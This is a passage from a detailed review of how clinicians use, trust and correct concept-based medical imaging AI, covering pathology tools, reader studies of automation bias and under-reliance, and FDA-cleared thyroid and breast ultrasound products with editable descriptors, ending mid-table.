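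Participants said that xPath took less effort and reduced their workload. Searching a slide for dividing cells is tedious, so reviewing candidates may feel easier even when it takes longer. The effort rating is unreliable because the published average for xPath, 0.91, is below the scale's minimum of 1. The workload ratings, 5.83 for xPath and 2.17 for the viewer, are more plausible.

All 12 participants preferred xPath to the viewer, nine of them "totally". But seven also said they would rather use a microscope and a glass slide than a digital interface. The study had no microscope group, so it compared xPath only with a tool that many participants already disliked.

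In all three mistakes made with xPath, the grade was too low. Gu and colleagues attribute them to over-reliance, with participants checking the listed evidence and missing features that the software had failed to detect. One participant said, "I got caught up in looking at the boxes". A list of detected cells makes false findings easy to remove but doesn't help a pathologist find missing ones. To add a mitosis, she has to search the slide as she would without the software.

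Some participants did search when they had a reason to. After reviewing the evidence in one case, a participant had 19 mitoses, one short of grade 3. They looked further, found five more and called the tumour grade 3. The rule made it obvious that one more mitosis would change the grade, which a doctor couldn't have seen from a head they can't read.

### Corrections that pathologists did not make

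A study of an earlier tool from UCLA shows that specialists may not bother to correct a model even when they can. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*, tested Impetus, which looks for breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. Impetus has no named concepts. It draws two boxes around areas that look unlike the rest of the slide, and users can retrain the model as they work by marking any area as "tumour" or "normal". When the model's confidence is high enough, Impetus also fills in a diagnosis.

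Eight pathologists at UCLA, with 1 to 43 years of experience, diagnosed 12 slides with Impetus and four with an ordinary viewer. The researchers included the viewer to give participants a point of reference. They analysed behaviour and comments, not diagnostic accuracy.

The pathologists nearly always started with the boxes, and some found them helpful. But the boxes often surrounded areas they would not have chosen, and the general explanation that these were "visual outliers" didn't help them understand a particular box. They didn't know what to conclude about the rest of the slide, and one asked whether to assume that everything outside the boxes was normal. A second display, which coloured the whole slide by how unusual each part looked, seemed redundant because it took more effort to read and suggested no action.

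Retraining failed for a different reason. Participants understood it and said they were willing to help, but they almost always labeled areas that Impetus had already boxed, and only one person looked for other areas to label. Gu and colleagues had expected participants to add more labels when they saw a mistake in the model's predictions. Instead, the pathologists ignored the prediction and diagnosed the slide by hand, which was quicker than teaching the model. Impetus did not show them whether a label had made any difference.

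Concept override has an advantage here because the result of a correction appears at once and concerns the patient on the screen. But a pathologist who knows the grade can write it in her report, and correcting the software's list as well is extra work unless the hospital needs the list.

Participants quickly confirmed large tumours that Impetus had found but re-examined slides that it had confidently classified as negative. This makes sense because one cluster of tumour cells proves that a node is positive, while a negative diagnosis requires a search of the whole slide. Gu and colleagues saw no automation bias with Impetus, partly because users distrusted the model. They suggest that the software should still show the five most suspicious areas on slides it classifies as negative. xPath could similarly show suspicious areas for each criterion it marks as absent, so that pathologists know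 where to start looking for missed findings.

### Do specialists prefer outputs they can edit?

*From Insights to Interface* (Arun, Dahlem and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest claim that specialists want editable outputs. The study showed a prototype to five ophthalmologists at a German clinic, with 1 to 22 years of experience. The prototype displayed photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, marked areas of interest, suggested diagnoses with confidence scores and drafted notes that the doctors could accept or reject. The doctors also adjusted measurements such as the amount of fluid or the size of a lesion. The AI results were simulated, so the study could not test whether these adjustments improved diagnosis.

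The prototype scored 82.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, which the researchers describe as excellent. They also report a strong preference for interpretable and editable outputs. This conclusion rests on what the ophthalmologists said while using the prototype and in interviews. The study did include direct comparisons of alternative designs, but none of them set an editable output against a fixed one:

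| Design choice | Preferred version | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a measurement | number with up and down arrows, not free text | 3 of 5 |
| Choosing a diagnosis | buttons, not a drop-down list | 4 of 5 |
| Placing AI suggestions | below the notes, not within them | 4 of 5 |
| Wording AI suggestions | factual statements, not questions | 5 of 5 |
| Viewing scans | gallery at the bottom, not current scan as main view | 5 of 5 |

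Even a unanimous vote among five people is weak evidence. If ophthalmologists in general had no preference, all five would still agree about one time in 16. Arun and colleagues point out that five participants are often enough to find the main usability problems, which is a more modest aim than measuring a preference.

Doctors may also value an edit function they rarely use. In the experiments on editable concepts, many participants never edited any. A hospital that buys software because its doctors asked for editable findings would learn more from a month of usage logs than from the doctors' ratings.

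The comments are more useful as design advice. One doctor wanted to give a one-line reason when rejecting a suggestion. The researchers' planned system stores the AI's output separately from the clinician's override, so an auditor could see both. Recording the reason too would help the auditor distinguish a misread scan from a disagreement about what a finding means.

### Which findings to show and what to put beside them

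Specialists seem to want access to many findings but to look at only a few. SMILY's users asked for more sliders. Participants using xPath, which has eight criteria, tended to start with one, usually the mitotic count, and turned to the others if it didn't settle the grade. One who had seen a very high count said "I'm done", but others checked the remaining criteria anyway. Gu and colleagues recommend "focus plus context", a design in which the screen gives most space to the finding that matters most for this patient and keeps the others within reach. This would suit a thyroid model with five features, and it seems almost unavoidable for a skin model with 22 or 48. The drawback is that the software chooses the focus, so a busy doctor may never open the most important finding if the software highlights a different one.

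Some findings aren't worth automating for a specialist. Most xPath users thought it was faster to look for brain invasion themselves because it is visible at low magnification, and ophthalmologists objected to suggestions that repeated what was already in their notes. Pathologists gained most from help with small, scattered features such as mitoses. Arun and colleagues found that trainees valued the marked areas for learning, while senior doctors wanted fewer suggestions and ignored those that added nothing.

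Participants in the xPath study rated the helpfulness of each part of the interface from 1 to 7. They preferred seeing evidence next to a finding to seeing a number.

| Part of xPath | Average rating |
|---|---|
| List of criteria | 6.50 |
| Approve, decline and uncertain buttons | 6.00 |
| Sample images for each criterion | 6.00 |
| Heatmap of the whole slide | 5.58 |
| Saliency map for a sample | 5.17 |
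| Confidence level | 3.92 |
| Probability | 3.83 |

The two numbers may have scored badly partly because the text was small and hard to read. Still, ophthalmologists made the same complaint about measurements without a location. One asked, "Where exactly is this fluid being measured?" A cropped image lets doctors judge the finding themselves. In SMILY, for example, the fused-glands slider at its highest setting returned some harmless stroma, in which small dots resemble extremely fused glands. Users could see the mistake because the results were pictures, but they could not have seen it in a concept bottleneck that displayed only "fused glands: 0.9".

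The xPath participants were willing to spend more time to see more evidence. They said they would rather reject false findings than miss real ones, and Gu and colleagues advise setting the software to show doubtful candidates. One participant noted that pathologists have different thresholds for calling a cell a mitosis, which suggests letting users adjust the setting. But the extra time, about a minute per case, was measured on small, cropped slides. A real meningioma case often has more than ten full slides and takes an average resident about an hour, so the study doesn't show whether xPath would save or add time in a hospital.

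Designers also try to match the order in which specialists work. xPath presents a provisional grade and then its evidence, much as a trainee would present a case to a senior pathologist. One participant compared it to "a first-year resident marking everything". Chen, Gomez and colleagues took a similar approach to cytopathology, the study of loose cells, in *An interactive and explainable AI approach to improve human-machine teaming* (2026). Their system analyses every cell on a slide, groups the cells by appearance and applies readable rules to the mix of groups to decide the cancer subtype. Pathologists can open the groups and inspect the cells.

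The system classified 87.5 per cent of uveal melanomas (a cancer of the eye) and 93.1 per cent of cervical cancers correctly, which compared well with black-box models. In a user study, pathologists praised its accuracy, its explanations and its resemblance to standard diagnostic procedure. Neither result shows that pathologists diagnosed better with the system, because the percentages are for the model alone and the praise is only what pathologists said they liked. Overriding the system also differs from overriding a concept bottleneck. An algorithm forms the cell groups, so a pathologist has to recognise what a group represents before she can say that the software has put a cell in the wrong one.

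## Reader studies of explanations and of wrong AI advice

A clinician can correct a model's findings only if she notices an error in them. The studies of editable findings involved few specialists and recorded little about the errors those specialists missed. Larger reader studies have measured how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice, but in nearly all of them the clinicians were given a prediction to accept or reject and had no findings to edit.

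### Findings that clinicians can read but not change

Chanda and colleagues came closest to testing a read-only list of concepts, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024). Their system classified magnified images of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless naevus. It also listed the findings behind its answer in dermatologists' terms and marked where they appeared on the lesion. In three stages, 116 dermatologists diagnosed lesions first without assistance, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation.

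The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from about 66 to 72 per cent when they saw the AI's diagnosis, and to about 73 per cent when the explanation was added. The second increase was small enough to be due to chance, but confidence and trust rose significantly with the explanation. This is a mixed result if clinicians are expected to correct the AI's findings, because a dermatologist who feels surer of every answer, including the wrong ones, has less reason to check them. All participants went through the stages in the same order, so some of the later gains may have come from practice.

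In a follow-up with eye-tracking equipment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions. Balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations than with a plain AI system. The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the system or when the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpreted as mental effort. Doctors evidently look harder when they disagree with the software, so those persuaded by a wrong finding lack that prompt to check it.

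Gastroenterologists were less impressed by the explanations in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), which came from three methods for explaining a deep network that detects abnormalities in the gut. The researchers concluded that none of the methods met the requirements for clinical use, though the explanations could still help developers of such models. They suggest that better datasets and more careful presentation might change this. The study collected doctors' opinions, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would have changed any diagnoses.

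Averages can also hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Nicolson and colleagues then added explanations based on prototypes, which are example images that the model compares with the new scan. Some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them. The sonographers' confidence rose, but the explanations had no significant effect on their trust in the model or their reliance on it.

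Some studies include no wrong advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports an online experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Its analysis covers six cases, all with correct AI advice. Doctors in such an experiment do best by agreeing with everything, so a good score is no evidence that a doctor would catch an error.

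### When wrong advice overturns a right answer

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a real model's errors in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast and bowel tissue. The experts did this first without the model and then, at least two weeks later, with its estimate beside the image. The screen also showed the cells the model had detected and prototype explanations.

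The researchers trained the model on only one of the study's three image collections. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, as a model might when moved to a new hospital. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

The model reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. Laboratories often need to know only whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test, and the threshold for direct DNA sequencing is 25 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold.

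By this measure, following the model's advice did slightly more harm than good. In 560 aided estimates, the experts switched sides to agree with the model 67 times. They went from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The 38 harmful switches, about 7 per cent of all aided estimates, are the study's measure of automation bias. In an earlier review, the figure was 6 to 11 per cent in other medical specialties.

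The 7 per cent is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the model was right and could not have misled anyone, so it is not the risk of being misled by wrong advice. If the model had been on the wrong side of the threshold for 140 of the estimates (an invented figure), the 38 harmful switches would mean that it misled experts in 27 per cent of those cases. But some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the model, because an expert who estimates 27 per cent one month might say 23 per cent for the same case the next. The study did not include a second unaided round, which would have shown how often that happens.

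The researchers also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure that one has been shown. They fitted this equation to the estimates:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × model's estimate

The experts gave the model's estimate almost as much weight as their own. If an expert's own estimate for an image is 30 per cent and the model gives 10 per cent when the correct figure is 30, the equation predicts a final estimate almost 9 points lower, which could take the sample below the threshold for sequencing. Under time pressure, the weight given to the model's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight given to the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

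Giving weight to a second opinion is often sensible, because averaging two independent estimates usually beats relying on one. Part of the 0.44 may also not be the model's influence, since an expert who looks again and gets closer to the truth will also get closer to any model that is roughly right, even if she ignores it. More worryingly, the experts still moved towards the model when its estimate was worse than their own, although they moved less.

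More experienced experts relied on the model less, while those who felt more confident using it relied on it more. Overall, confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the model. In the melanoma study, the rise in dermatologists' confidence may therefore be a warning sign as well as a benefit.

These results apply fairly directly to concept sliders, because a predicted concept value is also a number that the clinician sees before choosing her own. A radiologist who would have put the chance of an irregular margin at 0.2 might enter 0.5 after seeing the model's 0.8, a correction in the right direction but too small. Oracle corrections leave this effect out.

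### Ignoring advice that was right

Clinicians also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, studied this with 125 participants from ten countries. Each participant checked the same 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull in three separate sessions. In one session there was no AI, in another the software gave its answer, and in a third it also marked the scan to explain that answer.

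*The Lancet Digital Health* published what is almost certainly the same experiment in 2026. Drawing on the journal version, Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and the other 75 were trainees or doctors from other fields. The AI was wrong on 20 per cent of the scans.

Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a right diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). At that ratio, a clinician who is right 80 per cent of the time on her own would be right about 88 per cent of the time. The odds ratio covers only cases where the AI was right, and it combines the benefits of the AI's answer and the annotations. Gaube and colleagues report that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance most on difficult scans that showed a bleed.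 Clinicians read scans about two seconds faster with correct annotated advice, but that difference could be due to chance.

The study's main finding is that rejecting correct advice did more damage than following wrong advice. How far this generalises depends on how often the AI is right. If an AI reads 40 of 50 scans correctly, a clinician who rejects 10 per cent of its correct answers and follows 30 per cent of its wrong ones makes four mistakes of the first kind and three of the second. She makes more mistakes by rejecting correct advice, even though she is much worse at spotting wrong advice, because the AI gives four times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

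A doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because of the software also does worse than they would have alone, whereas one who rejects its warning about a bleed they would have missed anyway does no worse.

*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar pattern across six tasks, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays and endoscopy. More than 300 medical professionals gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Participants ignored good advice more often than they trusted bad advice, and ignoring good advice hurt their performance more.

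When clinicians can override concepts, under-reliance means changing findings that the model got right, which can cancel out the clinicians' good corrections. If location marks make doctors more willing to accept a correct diagnosis, they might also make doctors less likely to change correct findings. The brain-scan annotations showed where to look, but a concept value such as "irregular margin: 0.9" does so only if the designers add a mark to the image.

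### When software withholds its predictions

Developers could try to prevent automation bias by hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians from nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians reviewed case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. They decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and whether to give the standard treatment for each. Patients could have more than one of these conditions, or none.

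Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. In the AI cases, 125 clinicians saw every prediction. For the other 134, the software replaced wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and also hid a few correct ones so that the filter was not perfect. A real product would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so its filter would probably be much less accurate.

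The table covers only the conditions for which the software had something to hide. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

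Wrong predictions clearly did harm. Hiding them returned unnecessary treatment to its usual level, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more than when they worked without AI.

Earlier evaluations of this idea used simulations, which assumed that a clinician who gets no prediction decides as she would without AI. On that assumption, hiding the predictions would have raised accuracy from 50 to 62 per cent. In the experiment, accuracy reached 55 per cent, although the 7-point difference from the simulated result was not statistically significant. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have affected the later ones.

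Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. When the software showed no prediction for a condition, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. Or the conditions for which the software did show a prediction may have come to mind more easily. The share of needed treatments missed rose 13 percentage points from baseline among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice, and 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the group that had used decision support also contained more physicians and more older clinicians.

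Designers of concept-based models could easily create the same problem if, as a precaution, they leave a finding blank when the concept predictor is unsure and ask the clinician to fill it in. A radiologist who sees "solid", "hypoechoic" and an empty box for the margin may take the blank to mean that the margin is unremarkable. A list of findings is more like the respiratory task than a single diagnosis is, because the software fills in some items and leaves others open. Requiring the clinician to choose between "present", "absent" and "cannot tell" might help, though nobody in this study tested that.

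### Noticing that a model has got worse

A hospital also depends on its clinicians to notice when a model's performance declines. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study of this, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, that used heart sounds instead of images. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify the sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and 0.

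The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. In the last stage every AI answer was wrong, so physicians had to reject it to diagnose correctly. They did so more often than not, but far less reliably than one would hope. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked.

These results make it less certain that a radiologist would notice a series of visibly wrong findings after a change of scanner. However, the physicians in the heart-sound study had no findings to check, and 38 per cent were still in training. Counting how often clinicians override each concept would be a safer way to detect such errors.

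Some researchers recommend that clinicians commit to their own diagnosis before they see the software's. This did not improve performance in the heart-sound study. In the final stage, physicians who committed first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. However, the researchers had deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw in that stage, so many of the early commitments may also have been wrong. The professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* also answered first, and their main error was ignoring good advice. Committing first may protect a doctor's judgement from the software's mistakes but also make the doctor harder to correct.

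### Do explanations expose errors or hide them?

Concept-based models could help clinicians catch errors, because a wrong finding is easier to check than a wrong diagnosis. They could also make errors more convincing, because plausible reasons make a diagnosis look better supported. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) say that explanations from language models can help physicians understand and verify the reasoning behind a diagnosis. But to verify it, a physician has to compare the explanation with the patient, and she may just read it and agree.

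In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays with 220 physicians. Local explanations marked the relevant part of the image, while global ones showed similar images from earlier patients. When the AI was right, physicians were correct 92.8 per cent of the time with local explanations and 85.3 per cent with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. Local explanations therefore made good advice more persuasive but didn't help physicians reject bad advice. The X-rays that the AI got wrong may also have been harder, so bad advice may not be the only cause of the very low scores.

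Written explanations may be more persuasive than marks on an image. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) cites research suggesting that people rely more on AI systems that communicate in language, because language makes the systems seem human. In its own experiment, 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with AI advice. They relied on the advice too much when it came with written explanations, and adding saliency maps to the text reduced this over-reliance. Concept-based models may carry the same risk, because their explanations are lists of words. The result also supports the pathologists who wanted to see the evidence next to each finding when they used xPath, the tumour-grading tool.

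A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 examined explanations that a language model wrote for skin disease diagnosis. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians performed best and resisted wrong advice better when they saw only the prediction. Explanations shown before users had formed their own view increased reliance on the AI. DHInsights, a digital-health news site, gives a more favorable account of explanations in what appears to be the same study. It reports that the difference in physicians' accuracy with and without explanations was not statistically significant, and that explanations helped physicians to be confident when they were right and cautious when they were wrong.

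That second result matters for override because a doctor who doubts the model mainly when it is wrong will check its findings in the cases that need correcting, even if her average accuracy has not changed. The overall rise in confidence in the melanoma study is less useful because it doesn't show whether doctors became more confident specifically in correct diagnoses.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts tended to trust the AI's diagnoses of skin disease even when the diagnoses were wrong, while clinicians were more likely to recognise the mistakes. This supports the assumption that dermatologists would spot wrong skin findings better than lay people.

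Unlike these explanations, the findings listed by a plain concept bottleneck determine the diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis must therefore come from a wrong value for a finding, from the diagnosis head, or from something the list omits. A clinician who compares the list with the image can catch only the wrong values.

In the earlier thyroid example, the radiologist could see that the shape finding was wrong. Now suppose the nodule really is solid, hypoechoic and tall, but is benign, and a feature outside the list would have shown this. The radiologist would see that every listed finding is correct, which may make her more certain of a wrong conclusion. Showing concepts could therefore reduce over-reliance on the model for some patients and increase it for others, and a study that reports only average accuracy would not show either effect.

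### An experiment that could separate the two effects

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to the four levels of support that Bogani and colleagues gave lay people, from no AI to a diagnosis with editable findings. They would also need to sort the cases by what the model got wrong. The table shows the change each theory predicts when clinicians see the diagnosis with findings that they can't edit, rather than the diagnosis alone.

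| Case | If findings expose errors | If findings persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis, one finding visibly wrong | Fewer accept the diagnosis | More accept it |
| Wrong diagnosis, all findings right | Little change | More accept it |
| Right diagnosis, one finding visibly wrong | More reject the diagnosis | Fewer reject it |
| Right diagnosis, all findings right | Little change | Fewer reject it |

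The second row is the most informative. Those cases contain no wrong finding to catch, so any rise in acceptance must come from persuasion. In the first row, the findings may both persuade clinicians and help them catch errors, and comparing the two rows would give a rough estimate of how much error-catching the findings add. The third row would show whether a minor mistake in the list puts clinicians off a correct diagnosis. The group with editable findings would show whether changing a value has any benefit beyond reading it and rejecting the result.

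How researchers introduce errors would affect a study's results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers of varying experience examined brain scans, some with false-positive AI findings. The researchers first showed them five correct AI findings to build their trust, and told them to look at the software's marks before the original scan. These choices make automation bias easier to detect, but probably also more common than in a clinic where radiologists look at the scan first. A real model's errors, like those in the tumour-cell study, would be more believable than errors invented for the experiment.

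Each clinician should read some cases twice without AI, so that the researchers can measure how often diagnoses change without AI advice. The AI should also be wrong at a realistic rate. If half of its diagnoses were wrong, readers would soon become suspicious of all of them.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the dermatology slider study. Suppose clinicians accept 40 per cent of wrong diagnoses when they see the diagnosis alone and 30 per cent when they also see the findings. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 350 independent readings of wrong diagnoses in each group. But readings by the same person tend to be similar. If each clinician read ten wrong diagnoses, and the correlation between each clinician's readings were 0.1, each group would need about 670 readings, or 67 clinicians. The survey on respiratory failure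 recruited 259 clinicians, almost enough for all four groups, but they read only nine cases each, which took about 20 minutes. If the model were right 80 per cent of the time, each clinician would have to read 50 cases, as in the brain-scan trial, to see ten wrong diagnoses, and 100 cases if the researchers wanted ten from each of the first two rows.

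## Cleared devices with descriptors that clinicians can edit

Clinicians can already buy imaging software that fills in named findings that they can edit. The best-documented products analyse ultrasound images of the thyroid or breast, and the FDA has cleared them as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. The main evidence of what an edit does comes from the public clearance summaries, which the manufacturers write.

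Editing a descriptor might change only a word in the report, or it might also change the risk category used to decide whether the patient has a biopsy.

### SMART-T and SMART-B

See-Mode Technologies' SMART-T, which the FDA cleared on 9 September 2024, comes closest to a concept bottleneck. It finds nodules on thyroid ultrasound, draws a box around each one and assigns the five TI-RADS descriptors. In the FDA (2024) summary, See-Mode describes the TI-RADS level as "calculated" from the American College of Radiology's chart, so the diagnosis head is the same points table that radiologists use.

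A clinician reviews the draft report and can change anything in it before signing. See-Mode does not state whether the software recalculates the level when she changes a descriptor. If it does, SMART-T offers concept override with a head that she can check by hand. If it doesn't, a clinician who changes "taller than wide" to "wider than tall" has to lower the level herself, or the report could list findings worth 4 points beside a level that requires 7.

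SMART-B, the same company's product for breast ultrasound, was cleared on 28 July 2026. It outputs a BI-RADS category and five descriptors: shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and posterior features. See-Mode does not state whether the category comes from the descriptors, but its wording suggests that the software predicts the two separately. In a comparison of the two products published by the FDA (2026), the thyroid level is again "calculated" from a chart, while the breast algorithms "generate" both the category and the descriptors. See-Mode also tested the category as the output of "multi-class algorithms". BI-RADS also has no published points table from which the software could calculate a category.

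None of this proves that the category is separate from the descriptors, because See-Mode could have trained a head that takes the descriptors as its input. But if it is separate, changing an irregular shape to an oval one doesn't update the category, and the radiologist has to change both. She can remove the box that marks the lesion, but she can't redraw it.

### BU-CAD

TaiHao Medical's BU-CAD also analyses breast ultrasound. The FDA (2021) cleared it on 21 December 2021, and Innolitics, a medical-software firm, republishes the summary. TaiHao explains what an edit can't do more clearly than See-Mode does. The software computes a score from 0 to 100 from a rectangle around the lesion, and the score corresponds to a BI-RADS category:

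| Score | BI-RADS category |
|---|---|
| 0–25 | 2 |
| 26–50 | 3 |
| 51–97 | 4 |
| 98–100 | 5 |

BU-CAD also displays five descriptors. Users can modify the results, but TaiHao notes that the score stays the same unless they redraw the rectangle. For example, if the software reports a spiculated (spiky) margin and a score of 98, a radiologist can change the margin to "circumscribed" (well defined), but the score will still be 98. To change the conclusion, she also has to replace the category, which is an output override.

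Redrawing the rectangle changes the region the software analyzes, but it doesn't record a finding. The score may change as a result, and the radiologist can't know the new score in advance.

A newer product, BeamWorks' CadAI-B Dx, has similar outputs. The FDA cleared it on 12 August 2026, according to Innolitics (2026), whose entry lists a malignancy score with corresponding BI-RADS categories and the same five descriptors.

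### Koios DS and its optional side path

Koios DS handles both breast and thyroid ultrasound. The user marks a thyroid nodule in two views, and the software suggests the five descriptors, which Koios Medical describes as "user-editable" in its summary of version 3.0. The software "subsequently" maps them to a risk level under either TI-RADS or the American Thyroid Association's system. This order implies that the risk level reflects any edits, although Koios does not describe the recalculation.

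The software also estimates the risk of cancer directly from the image. Koios calls this estimate the "AI Adapter". Under TI-RADS it adds or subtracts points, so the total is

total = points for the descriptors + a(x)

where a(x) is the adapter's contribution. It is a side path, so editing a descriptor leaves it unchanged. In the example below, the adapter's two points are invented, and the other values come from the TI-RADS table.

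| | Predicted | After the shape edit |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 2 | 2 |
| Very hypoechoic | 3 | 3 |
| Shape | taller than wide: 3 | wider than tall: 0 |
| Margin and bright spots | 0 | 0 |
| Points for the descriptors | 8 (TR5) | 5 (TR4) |
| Adapter | +2 | +2 |
| Total | 10 (TR5) | 7 (TR5) |

The radiologist's correction would lower the nodule to TR4 without the adapter, but the adapter keeps it at TR5, so at 1.2 cm the advice is still a biopsy. Some of the adapter's points may also reflect the tall shape she just corrected.

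Koios handles this better than most research models because the physician can see the adapter's contribution and exclude it. However, excluding it also removes anything useful the adapter detected in that nodule.

The software never predicts extrathyroidal extension (growth of the nodule beyond the gland), so the user has to select it from the list of margins. This finding adds 3 points to the TI-RADS score.

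For the breast, Koios DS assigns one of four risk categories from the image, and the only descriptors it classifies are shape and orientation. The thyroid design remained the same in version 3.6, which the FDA cleared on 15 November 2024, according to the summary in Innolitics' *Koios DS* (2024). The *Koios DS* entry in AccessGUDID, the official American device register, lists version 3.x as in commercial distribution.

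### S-Detect on Samsung's ultrasound machines

Samsung Medison builds a similar tool, S-Detect, into its ultrasound machines. In the thyroid version, users can click a descriptor to modify it, according to the company's *Quick guide to S Detect for Thyroid* (2025). The software fills in some descriptors, shown in blue, and leaves others, shown in white, for the user. The *Quick guide to S Detect for Breast* (2025) lists six automatic items and four that start as "Unselected", an explicit label that avoids the ambiguity of an empty box.

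S-Detect suggests only whether a lesion is likely to be benign or malignant. In the breast version, the user decides the BI-RADS category (Samsung Medison, 2024). It is not established whether editing a descriptor changes the suggestion.

The American record for S-Detect is also less extensive. An Innolitics digest of the clearance for Samsung's HS50 and HS60 machines lists "S-Detect for Breast Lite" among the functions Samsung tested and says the clearance needed no clinical study. A guide to the thyroid version does not prove that the FDA has cleared that version.

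| Product | Source of the level or category | Effect of editing a descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| SMART-T | TI-RADS chart applied to the descriptors | Changes the report; automatic recalculation not stated |
| SMART-B | Algorithms, probably separate from the descriptors | Changes the report; probably not the category |
| BU-CAD | Score computed from the image | Changes the report, not the score |
| Koios DS (thyroid) | Descriptors plus an optional image-based modifier | Changes the descriptor part, not the modifier |
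| S-Detect (breast) | User chooses the BI-RADS category | Changes the descriptor; effect on the suggestion not established |

### What the reader studies found

Four of these products have reader studies in their clearance summaries, which compare the readers' AUC for cancer with and without the software.

| Product | Cases | Readers | Rise in AUC with the software (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
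| SMART-T | 600 | 18 | 0.022 (−0.012 to 0.056) |
| SMART-B | 589 | 16 | 0.073 (0.032 to 0.113) |
| BU-CAD | 628 | 16 | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.056) |
| Koios DS, thyroid | 650 | 15 | 0.083 (0.066 to 0.099) |
| Koios DS, breast | 900 | 15 | 0.037 (0.030 to 0.044) |

The breast figure for Koios comes from an earlier version of the software. The table can't be used to rank the products, because the studies used different cases, readers and measures. In the See-Mode and BU-CAD studies, readers got credit for a cancer only if they also marked it in the right place. For SMART-B, the AUC that included location rose from 0.824 to 0.897, but the ordinary AUC, which ignores location, rose only from 0.893 to 0.909. Much of the gain in the first measure therefore came from boxes that matched the experts' boxes more closely.

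SMART-B also made radiologists more likely to call a lesion suspicious. Sensitivity rose by 8.0 percentage points and specificity fell by 4.4. Among 1,000 women of whom 100 had cancer, that would mean about 8 more cancers caught and 40 more false alarms. See-Mode defends this trade-off because it considers a missed cancer more harmful than a false alarm.

The effect of BU-CAD varied widely between readers, which the averages don't show. Together, the 16 readers dropped 790 false alarms on benign lesions and raised 523 new ones when they used the software. One radiologist had 75 fewer false alarms with it, and another had 47 more.

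SMART-T's clearest result was for the TI-RADS level, where readers' agreement with the reference rose from 51.1 to 60.0 per cent. Two expert radiologists set the reference level, and a third settled disagreements, so the figure measures agreement with a panel, not cancer detection. See-Mode established cancer by needle biopsy or two years of follow-up, and the gain in detecting it could have been zero.

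### Did readers correct the software's findings?

The SMART-T study reports the accuracy of each descriptor for the radiologists alone, the radiologists with the software, and the software alone. See-Mode did not count edits, but these percentages allow an estimate of the edits' combined effect.

| Agreement with the expert panel (%) | Radiologists alone | With SMART-T | SMART-T alone |
|---|---|---|---|
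| Composition | 80.4 | 84.9 | 86.7 |
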